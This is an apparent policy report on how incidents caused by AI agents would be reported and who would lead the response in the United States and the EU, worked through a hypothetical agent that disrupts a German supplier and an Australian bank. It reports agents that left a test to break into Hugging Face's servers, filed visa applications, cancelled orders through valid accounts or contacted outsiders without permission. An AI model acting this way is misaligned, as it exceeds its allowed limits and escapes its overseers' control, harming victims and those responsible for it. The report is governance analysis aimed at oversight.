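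Most private companies in the United States still have no general duty to tell CISA about an attack. CIRCIA, passed in 2022, will create one for critical infrastructure once CISA's rule takes effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule had been with the White House since 1 October and was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the likely effective date. The rule would exempt companies that report to another federal agency if CISA has an information-sharing agreement with that agency. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes narrower duties that already apply: cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Department of War about an incident, and listed companies have four days to disclose one to investors once they judge it material.

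Australia has the shortest fixed deadline for infrastructure operators, at 12 hours. Its banks must also notify their supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), within 24 hours if a critical operation such as payments is down for longer than the limit the bank has set. The APRA duty is useful for AI incidents because it applies even without a security breach, such as when a power cut or an AI agent causes the outage.

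### The voluntary route in the United States

Under guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, developers should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. They can then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to National Law Review, these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

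If the guidance had existed in July, an account of Hugging Face's compromised servers would have gone to CISA, and OpenAI's explanation of how its agents left the test and what they were trying to achieve would have gone to CAISSI and the NSA. The split makes sense because the agencies have different expertise. But someone still has to put the two accounts together, and the developer decides whether to write the second one.

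CISA's new reporting form, introduced on 9 November, has fields for whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats, and uses a standard vocabulary to describe what the "adversary" did. This is meant to help CISA connect reports that look unrelated. An AI agent that breaks into a company uses many of the same techniques as a hacker, so CISA could probably match the traces it leaves. The form is less suited to an agent that places an unauthorised order through a valid account.

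The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and is designing a process for this, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

The guidance gives less help to companies that suffer damage. It calls for developers to notify them and share timelines and transcripts, but it is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party, and none of the victim companies it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author is an executive at a company that sells security services and so has an interest in the issue, but is right that a victim can follow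 the guidance only if it is also an AI developer.

### The test case from hour 0 to day 30

In the test case, an American developer's agent runs in Ireland and Singapore and disrupts a German hospital supplier and an Australian bank. Which reports are due depends on facts that the example has so far left open, so the timetable assumes the following:

- Hour 0 is the start of 1 December 2026, when both victims notice serious failures. Day 30 is 31 December, the day before the RAISE Act applies.
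- The supplier makes medical devices and is large enough for NIS2 to cover it. The bank's payment system is critical infrastructure under Australian law, and payments stay down beyond the bank's tolerance.
- Nobody is hurt, the damage is reversible and costs millions rather than billions, and no personal data or model weights are stolen.
- The developer is based in California, trained the underlying model itself, offers it in the EU and has signed the code of practice. It is neither a listed company nor a defence contractor.
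- The developer discovers its agent's role at hour 48. This is optimistic, since OpenAI took eight days after the attack on Hugging Face.
- The cloud providers' own services work normally. Singapore's rules, like NIS2, are assumed to require a report from a cloud provider only when its own service is affected.

| Time | Report | Recipient | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | None | Nobody | |
| By hour 12 | The bank reports a critical cyber incident | Australian Signals Directorate | Critical-infrastructure law |
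| By hour 24 | The bank reports that payments are down | APRA | Banking standard |
| By hour 24 | The supplier sends an early warning | Germany's cyber agency, the BSI | NIS2 |
| From hour 48 | The developer may describe the agent's actions | CISA, CAISSI and NSA | Voluntary |
| By hour 72 | The supplier sends a fuller assessment | BSI | NIS2 |
| By day 7 | The developer sends a first report, if it accepts that this is a serious incident | EU AI Office | AI Act and code of practice |
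| Day 17 | None, although California's 15 days would end here | Nobody | SB 53 does not apply |
| Day 30 | None; the supplier's final report is due a few days later | Nobody | NIS2 |

After one day, Germany and Australia each have a report of a failing computer system. The supplier has probably told the BSI that it suspects an attack. Neither report mentions an AI agent because neither victim knows that one is involved, and the two governments have no duty to exchange information about the reports.

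The developer learns the cause on the second day, but none of the laws in the table requires it to tell the German supplier, the Australian bank or either of their governments. The AI Office is the only public body with a plausible right to be told within the month, and that right depends on the disputed definition. If the developer took as long to find out as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, the deadline for telling the AI Office would move to day 13. It would move to day 59 if finding out took 54 days, which is how long OpenAI may have taken to find the Medicare breach.

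The developer does not have to report the incident to California, although it is based there. That could change if a German hospital had no spare device in stock and a patient was injured because a new device arrived late. The incident might then count as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If it did, the developer would have to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it.

Ireland and Singapore host the servers, but nobody has to notify them either. The cloud providers have no incident of their own to report, because their services are working as sold. The BSI would have reason to warn Ireland once technical evidence pointed there, but somebody would first have to supply that evidence. The AI safety institutes also have no right to a report. Australia's would again hear of the incident only if another agency thought to contact it.

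Suppose instead that the agent has a valid account with the German supplier and uses it to cancel hundreds of legitimate orders without being asked. It hasn't broken into anything and every computer works as designed, so the supplier may have no significant cyber incident to report. The developer has no serious incident to report unless the missing deliveries injure someone or cause serious damage. This is a control incident under the US guidance and could disrupt hospitals for days, yet it may not trigger any duty in the table.

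### Why the reports don't add up to one picture

This is partly because rules define an incident differently. Some count only harm that has happened, while others also count events that might have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for whether harm spread across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. If small disruptions are counted separately, each may fall below the threshold.

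Another reason is that reports tend to stay with the body that receives them. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests and allows, but doesn't require, the Office of Emergency Services to pass them to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena found that some state laws go further and restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about risks from models used internally. They consider this a mistake, since a state agency may lack the expertise to act on such information and the federal government would probably lead on any threat to national security. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements. But someone has to negotiate those agreements before an incident.

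NIS2 requires a national authority to inform other affected member states, and ENISA where appropriate, when a significant incident crosses borders within the EU. In the test case, this duty could cover notice between Germany and Ireland, but not notice to Australia. In the United States, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about serious incidents reported to it, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The bill as she describes it would keep lawmakers better informed but do nothing for a victim abroad.

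Shared formats would make reports easier to match. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop asked for them, along with contract terms requiring vendors to notify their customers of incidents. NIST now plans to look at what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Contracts could help with cloud providers in particular, because two companies can agree on a duty to notify even where no law imposes one. Such contracts do little for a victim that has no contract with either company, such as Hugging Face, the target of the attack.

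Companies also have reasons to say as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards were missing, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. Companies are also reluctant to reveal trade secrets. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed "differential disclosure", in which different recipients get different information. That may persuade companies to share more, but it means that no single recipient gets everything.

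### Near-misses and protection for candid reports

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways of tracing an AI agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must keep. Companies would have to fix the failures, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

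The events of 2026 make a strong case for requiring reports of near-misses. OpenAI's staff had warning signs from May onwards, but its agents had not yet harmed Hugging Face, so a law covering only actual harm would not yet have required a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near-misses in its working definition of an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that near-misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels are generally better suited to sharing and analysing them. Mandatory reporting could flood a small agency with trivial alerts, so it would need a threshold. But OpenAI's own staff had looked into the warnings before the attack and decided that the tests could continue. A voluntary channel would have relied on the same people to recognise that the warnings were worth passing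 on. A compromise would be to require a brief notice of serious control failures and leave minor anomalies to voluntary sharing. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar compromise on timing, in which the company sends a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency.

GovAI also wants governments to pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which would shield companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) likewise suggests liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, for firms that disclose near-misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, drew on evidence from other industries and found that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or when the duty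 to report comes with incentives such as safe harbours.

The objection is that protection can shield negligence. Suppose the developer in the test case skipped an obvious check on the agent's permissions, then promptly reported the incident. If reporting brought immunity from lawsuits, the supplier and the bank would pay for the developer's mistake, and other developers would have less reason to check permissions. In comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI called liability safe harbours risky because nobody yet knows how large the dangers are or how well the precautions work. LawAI was discussing protection for companies that follow recommended safety practices, but its argument applies at least as strongly to immunity for a company that has already caused harm.

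Protection can be narrower, as it is in aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends the EU's aviation rules as a model for Article 73 because they make reporting mandatory, protect the people who report from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed. Those rules protect pilots, engineers and other staff who make honest mistakes, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful violations. They don't excuse an airline from compensating its passengers.

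CIRCIA also takes a narrow approach. Once companies begin reporting under it, litigants will not be able to use a report, or documents written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court, but they will still be able to use the company's ordinary logs and emails. A similar rule for AI incidents would make candid reporting much less risky for the developer while leaving it liable for the original failure. The rule would work only if the logs survived, so GovAI's proposal on preserving data matters to victims as well as investigators. If the developer told the authorities everything and then deleted the agent's records, the German supplier would have little chance of proving negligence.

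## Who would lead the response in the United States?

If the developer in the test case reports what its agent has done, the federal government has to decide which agencies act and in what order. The United States has had a plan for dividing this work since 2016, but it works best when the agencies are trying to catch a hacker.

### The standing plan for cyber incidents

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three jobs that run side by side. When the incident is "significant", one agency leads each job:

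- The FBI, on behalf of the Department of Justice, leads the response to the threat. It collects evidence, establishes who is behind the incident, links related cases, looks for other victims and acts against the immediate danger.
- The Department of Homeland Security, whose cyber agency is now CISA, leads the work of helping victims. It gives them technical assistance and warns others who may have the same weakness.
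- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence, which includes analysing threats and identifying what the government does not yet know.

An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. When one occurs, the three leads work through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include other agencies, state governments, companies and foreign partners. The White House can set up such a group, as can any two of the agencies that usually attend its cyber meetings. The group cannot give its members orders, because the directive does not change any agency's powers or chain of command.

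The plan therefore has three leads and nobody in overall command. A White House committee above them, the Cyber Response Group, coordinates policy. The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" as the group's chair. Congress later created a National Cyber Director, who prepares plans for responding to major incidents and is required by law to see that agencies follow them. But the director cannot make an agency comply, according to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* (2021).

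Directive 41 appears to be still in force, as there is no public sign that a later president revoked it. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out how to carry out the directive, is overdue for replacement. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. In August 2025 it still described the update as under way. No final version seems to have followed, so the 2016 plan remains in place.

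The offices that would carry out the plan are also changing. In November 2026 President Trump replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). On 25 November the White House said it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The director's office will become part of the new structure, but the White House gave no completion date (EdexLive, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*).

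In November, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and the nominee for director was still before the Senate. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has since added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to hire over 400 more.

### Where an incident without a hacker fits badly

Directive 41 defines a cyber incident as any event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. Its opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. A break-in by an AI agent at another company therefore falls under the directive even if nobody told the agent to do it. The FBI's job of linking related cases would also have been useful in July, when OpenAI and Hugging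 Face each knew only part of what had happened.

The directive's division of work suits control incidents poorly. It gives the FBI the threat response because major cyber incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or some other link to national security. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) likewise describes law enforcement and intelligence work as a way to attribute the incident and hold the perpetrators accountable. But in a control incident, there may be no perpetrator. Attribution is easy once the developer recognises its own agent, and the urgent questions are then whether every copy has stopped, which passwords the agent still holds and why it left its task.

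Answering those questions takes people who understand AI agents. CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center have that expertise, but neither existed in 2016, so the directive doesn't name a role for them. They could join a coordination group, but only if someone thought to invite them. In September, Australia's AI Safety Institute heard late about the Medicare breach because nobody had thought to involve it.

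Notifying victims is another problem. Federal responders generally leave it to the "affected entity" to notify other affected companies and the public. That is considerate towards a company that has just suffered a break-in. But if responders also treated the developer as an affected entity, the developer would decide when to tell the victims of its own agent.

Some control incidents may fall outside the directive. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the October guidance counts unauthorised communication with outsiders as a possible control incident, and an agent can do that without endangering any computer. The guidance itself leaves the main decisions to the company running the agent and does not put any agency in charge. According to the summary in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the company should have a shutdown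 policy, preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and check that its monitoring works before it restarts anything.

### How the nuclear plan names a lead beforehand

The federal government has solved a similar problem for radiation. Nuclear incidents can involve power stations, weapons, hospital equipment or falling satellites, and different agencies know about each. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) therefore assigns a Lead Federal Agency for each type of incident in advance. The lead is generally the agency that owns, authorises or regulates the facility or activity that caused the incident, provided it has authority to manage federal actions on the site.

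If a commercial nuclear power station leaks radioactive material, its operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the state government. The NRC is the lead agency because it licenses the plant. It alerts the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies and starts the federal response. The operator deals with the danger inside the plant, while state and local authorities protect the people around it. If the leak affects areas beyond the site, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) may take over coordination of the federal response, but the NRC remains the main federal authority on site. If someone caused the leak deliberately, Homeland Security and FEMA lead the response and the FBI runs the criminal investigation.

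The annex also covers unlicensed material. The Coast Guard leads for some incidents in coastal areas, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads for most of the rest. If a state official asks the wrong agency for help, that agency must notify the right one.

The annex has limits that would also apply to an AI version. An incident may still have more than one lead agency, and the annex gives no agency new legal power. A different agency leads if the leak was deliberate, but a licensed plant already has a regulator that can begin work before anyone knows whether it was an accident.

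An AI version could not use the basic rule, because no federal agency licenses AI developers, but it could keep the default by having one agency take any AI incident that does not clearly belong to another. The president could name that agency without waiting for Congress, since Directive 41 was also a presidential decision. Bills that would designate a lead agency by law go further.

### The Super Intelligence Force

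Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, a post held by Susie Wiles when he announced it and now by Stephen Miller.

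Incidents soon became a large part of the Force's work. At its first official meeting on 15 October, it adopted its charter and divided the main tasks among its four leaders, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Leader | Main post | Task in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the White House Accord, at first with Cairncross |
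| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

The White House Accord is the voluntary agreement that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September. Michael's committee comes closest to planning for an incident. Its job is to design ways for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) and similar problems. Ferguson's committee brings together the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies.

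None of the four leaders comes from CISA or the FBI, which lead two of the three jobs under Directive 41. The White House's account of the meeting, reported by NDTV, does not cover how the new committees would work with a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. If an incident happened now, the committees and the Coordination Group could both reasonably claim to be coordinating the response.

The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Clayton said David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, would lead a risk study, presumably the same one. The White House gave a public account of the October meeting, but there seems to be no comparable account of a November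 one. In its announcement of 25 November, the White House mentioned the Force as an existing part of its work on infrastructure and AI.

The Force has 120 days to submit its own recommendations. Stan and Gold both count from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would make it 1 February. The 120 days may also limit how long the Force exists. MeriTalk describes them as the time the Force has to submit its recommendations, but CNA reports that the White House established the group itself for 120 days. If CNA is right, the only body with a general task of coordinating federal work on AI could cease to exist in February unless Trump extends it.

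### On what authority did the Force tell developers to report?

After learning that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications, the Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to Stan, the Force's leaders warned that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

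No public account identifies a law behind the demand. A president can tell federal agencies to coordinate their work, but imposing a duty on a private company normally requires a statute, a contract or a court order. In an interview on 17 October, days after the warning, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. This suggests that developers did not already have a general duty to report such incidents to the Force.

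The accord is a possible basis, but a weak one. The companies that signed it promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" and to work with independent auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but that does not make it enforceable in court. The FTC might be able to take action against a company that broke its public promises for deceiving customers, but it would have to prove the deception, and it could not bring such a case over the accord against developers that never signed it.

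The leaders' other jobs give them only some of the power the Force lacks. The intelligence director and the head of federal personnel do not regulate private companies. Michael may have influence over developers that want defence contracts. Ferguson heads the FTC, which can investigate and sue companies, but that power comes from its own statutes and would exist without the Force.

The demand is still useful, because companies that depend on government contracts or fear stricter rules have good reasons to comply with a request from the White House. But a developer might dispute that an event was serious, or wait for its lawyers to finish an investigation. The Force could then complain publicly or ask the FTC or the Justice Department to step in, but those agencies would need grounds of their own to act. The Force can coordinate, but it apparently has no legal right to be told about an event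 and no power of its own to investigate or order a stop.

### What the FBI and the FTC would investigate

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, has defined its role narrowly. At a Senate hearing before the Force existed, Senator Josh Hawley asked FBI Director Kash Patel about the attacks by AI agents. Patel said the bureau had limited resources and needed to pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reported that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

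Patel added that the government should not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal later changed and spread. That position does not cover a developer whose own agent breaks into a company without anyone instructing it to, as happened to Hugging Face. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

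The law makes such cases hard to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, refers repeatedly to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, especially if they did substantial damage. Nobody appears to have tried this against an AI developer yet.

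Whether the FBI sees a crime affects the response even if nobody goes to court. Under Directive 41, the FBI collects evidence, connects related incidents and finds other victims, as well as building criminal cases. It could do much of that work with a developer's cooperation. If the developer refused, the bureau would need a criminal investigation to compel logs and testimony, and its director has said he wants to save investigative resources for people with criminal intent. No other agency is assigned to take over the threat response when the FBI sees no crime.

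The FTC could fill part of the gap. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It can demand documents and testimony, and pursue unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to break into a computer, so its powers suit control incidents better than the hacking statute does. But the FTC is a consumer protection and competition agency whose investigations usually take months, and it has no operations centre for following an AI agent across networks overnight. It could help establish afterwards whether a developer had been careless, but it is an unlikely choice to lead the first hours of a response.

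### Who CAISSI answers to

CAISSI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for years and would be the obvious source of technical advice during an incident. It is formally part of the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November).

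This followed months of dispute over who should test AI models. In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. People quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said some colleagues thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Cairncross has since left.

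Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings awkward for the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this kind of work. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head.

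In an emergency, a team with direct access to the White House might get its advice heard much faster. But if CAISSI concluded that a developer had underestimated an incident, other agencies and foreign governments would want to know that politics had not shaped the finding. An informal reporting line makes that harder to show and leaves staff unsure whom to call first.

### Congress and the states

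Congress does not run emergency responses, but its committees can demand documents and call witnesses. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and plan to investigate AI companies once the new Congress meets in January, but they have not agreed which committee should do it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position.

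Without one committee in charge of AI, several committees could question the same developer about the same incident while each looked only at its own part. A new bipartisan group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, wants to respond faster. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out why and advise Congress. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, and the committees that can are still arguing over which of them should handle AI.

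State governments have their own powers. California's emergency office already receives certain reports from developers, and state attorneys general can sue companies under state consumer protection laws whatever the FBI decides. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won new attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. That may make state action more likely while the administration prefers voluntary commitments.

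Directive 41 allows states to join a coordination group, and the Force has promised to work with state law enforcement. Neither arrangement determines who goes first if, say, the FBI and a state attorney general both want the same logs. The nuclear plan makes the operator responsible inside the plant and state and local authorities responsible outside it, but an agent running across several clouds has no such physical boundary.

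### Are existing powers enough?

The administration thinks the country does not need a new AI regulator. Clayton argues that developers are responsible for what their products do, including when an autonomous agent breaks into a website. He wants them to help victims, repair the damage and prevent a repeat, and he would rely on the FTC and the Justice Department to act against developers that break the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he opposes exempting AI companies from liability. Trump argues that more regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China.

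There is a good practical case for this. The developer usually has the logs and can shut the system down, so a rule that makes it responsible applies to the party best able to act. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests without waiting for an order. General laws on fraud, hacking and consumer protection also apply to new technology, so an agency doesn't have to predict every way it could fail. Clayton says frank discussion with companies can keep the government informed without holding back their work.

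Critics reply that these powers mostly take effect after the damage is done and depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules for AI and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The year's incidents support the critics, especially on reporting, because no public body could act on OpenAI's early warnings without knowing about them.

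Making developers liable also leaves open who should lead the response. A court can order a company to compensate its victims years later, but the FBI, CISA and the Force still need to know which of them should call the company during the incident. The administration has partly accepted this by creating the Force and asking it to work out how government and industry should respond together. The administration could decide who leads without setting up a new regulator or giving anyone power to block a model.

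### Who would lead on the test case

Suppose the developer in the test case volunteers what it knows to CISA, CAISI and the NSA as soon as it recognises its own agent. Under Directive 41, the first agency to hear should quickly tell the others that need to know.

The agencies would then decide whether the incident is significant. Nobody is hurt and the damage runs to millions of dollars, but harm to foreign relations counts, so the disruption to a German supplier and an Australian bank might be enough. If the incident is significant, the agencies could form a coordination group with the usual three leads. If it isn't, each agency would still do its ordinary work, but none would lead under the directive.

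| Body | Likely role | Could it compel the developer to hand over logs? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Leads the threat response | Yes, with legal process in a criminal investigation |
| CISA | Leads help for victims | Probably not; it would ask for cooperation |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Leads intelligence support | No |
| CAISSI and the NSA's AI centre | Study what the agent did | No, their role here is voluntary |
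| FTC | May investigate the developer's conduct | Yes, in a consumer protection case |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and deals with the developer | Apparently not on its own |

Each of the three lead agencies would have trouble with its part. The FBI has no suspected criminal, only a developer that came forward. CISA's usual work is to help victims, but both victims are abroad and already have their own cyber agencies. The intelligence office may learn nothing about the agent that the developer doesn't already know.

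Clayton would probably become the leader in practice. He heads the intelligence office with one of the three roles and chairs the Force, which has already shown it will contact a developer directly and demand action. Neither position lets him order the developer to shut the agent down or tell the FBI to open a case, so his influence would come from his access to the president. The developer would still decide how to stop its agent.

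If the agent had only cancelled orders through a valid account, even Directive 41 might not apply, and the Force would be the only federal body with an obvious reason to convene the others. It could do so in December 2026, but its 120 days will have run out by March 2027. Unless Trump has extended it or named a successor to it by then, the developer might have no specific body to contact.

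## Who would lead the response in the European Union?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has an office with legal power over the developers of the largest AI models, wherever they are based. The EU also has a separate network for handling cyber crises. Both could be involved if an AI agent broke into a company, but it is much less clear which would take charge.

### How the AI Act divides authority

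The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is what a company builds on a model, such as a chatbot, a recruitment tool or an agent. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are lawful and safe, supervise most of the systems.

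Industries that already had a supervisor mostly keep it under the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke published the consolidated text of the rules in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a bank uses a high-risk AI system to provide financial services, such as deciding who gets a loan, the national financial supervisor also enforces the AI Act for that system. For AI in a medical device, the medical device authority enforces the Act, and the manufacturer reports most failures under medical device law alone. A government may choose a different authority in either sector, provided it coordinates with the existing supervisor.

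The original Act gave the AI Office powers over any system whose developer had also built the underlying model, but it did not clearly rule out national authorities supervising the same system. The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rules this out by making the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. The Office's exclusive role also covers systems built by a company in the same group as the model's developer, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

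| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the model's own developer or its corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system within a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that another company built on the model | National market surveillance authority |
| A high-risk system that a bank or insurer uses for financial services | Normally the financial supervisor |
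| AI in a medical device or similar regulated product | Normally that product's existing authority |

National authorities supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company built both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products, safety components of critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide. They also supervise the customers of AI developers. If a German retailer runs an agent bought from an American model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a German authority supervises the retailer.

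These exceptions depend on what a system is for, not on what it damages. An agent that disrupts a maker of medical devices is not a medical device, so the medical device authority does not become its supervisor. That makes it easier to tell who is responsible, because nobody has to wait until the full damage is known.

The omnibus puts the country where the damage occurs at a disadvantage. Under the Act's ordinary rule, a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system to the authorities of the country where it happened. When the AI Office has exclusive competence, the provider reports to it instead, and the AI Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is. For an American company, that could be Ireland even if all the damage was in Germany. A German authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office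 has up to four months to say whether it will. A national authority that handles a serious incident itself must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

For now, the AI Office's powers over models matter more than its powers over systems. The duties on the most capable models already apply, but most duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so a runaway agent would clearly break few of the current rules for systems.

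### How the EU responds to a cyber crisis

NIS2, the directive that requires companies in important sectors to report cyber incidents, also sets out how EU countries organise their response. Every member state must have at least one computer security incident response team, which receives reports, helps victims and warns others. These teams exchange technical information through an EU-wide network. Each country must also name at least one authority to manage major cyber crises and, if it names several, choose one to coordinate.

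Those crisis authorities meet in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. It helps governments build a shared account of what is happening, coordinate their responses and brief political leaders, but it cannot command its members. The network is meant for large-scale incidents, which NIS2 defines as those that one country cannot handle alone or that significantly affect at least two member states. ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, provides its secretariat and supports the response teams' network. ENISA can also review a major incident afterwards if the Commission or EU-CyCLONe asks and the country concerned approves.

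In June 2025 the member states adopted a blueprint for cyber crisis management, which describes how these bodies should work together. The response teams handle the technical work, EU-CyCLONe coordinates between governments, and the Council, where ministers meet, takes political decisions in the worst cases. The blueprint is a recommendation and leaves each country responsible for the response on its own territory.

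This arrangement resembles the American plan in Directive 41 because each body has a defined role but none is in overall command. It also has a similar weakness with control incidents. NIS2 covers events that compromise data or digital services, with or without an attacker, so it would cover a break-in by an agent acting without instructions. It applies less clearly when an agent uses a valid account to do something nobody wanted.

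### Who leads when both structures apply?

No EU document appears to settle who would lead. NIS2 dates from 2022, before the AI Act, and does not give the AI Office a role. The blueprint came later, but it is a plan for cybersecurity crises and does not appear to rank the AI Office against EU-CyCLONe or the national response teams.

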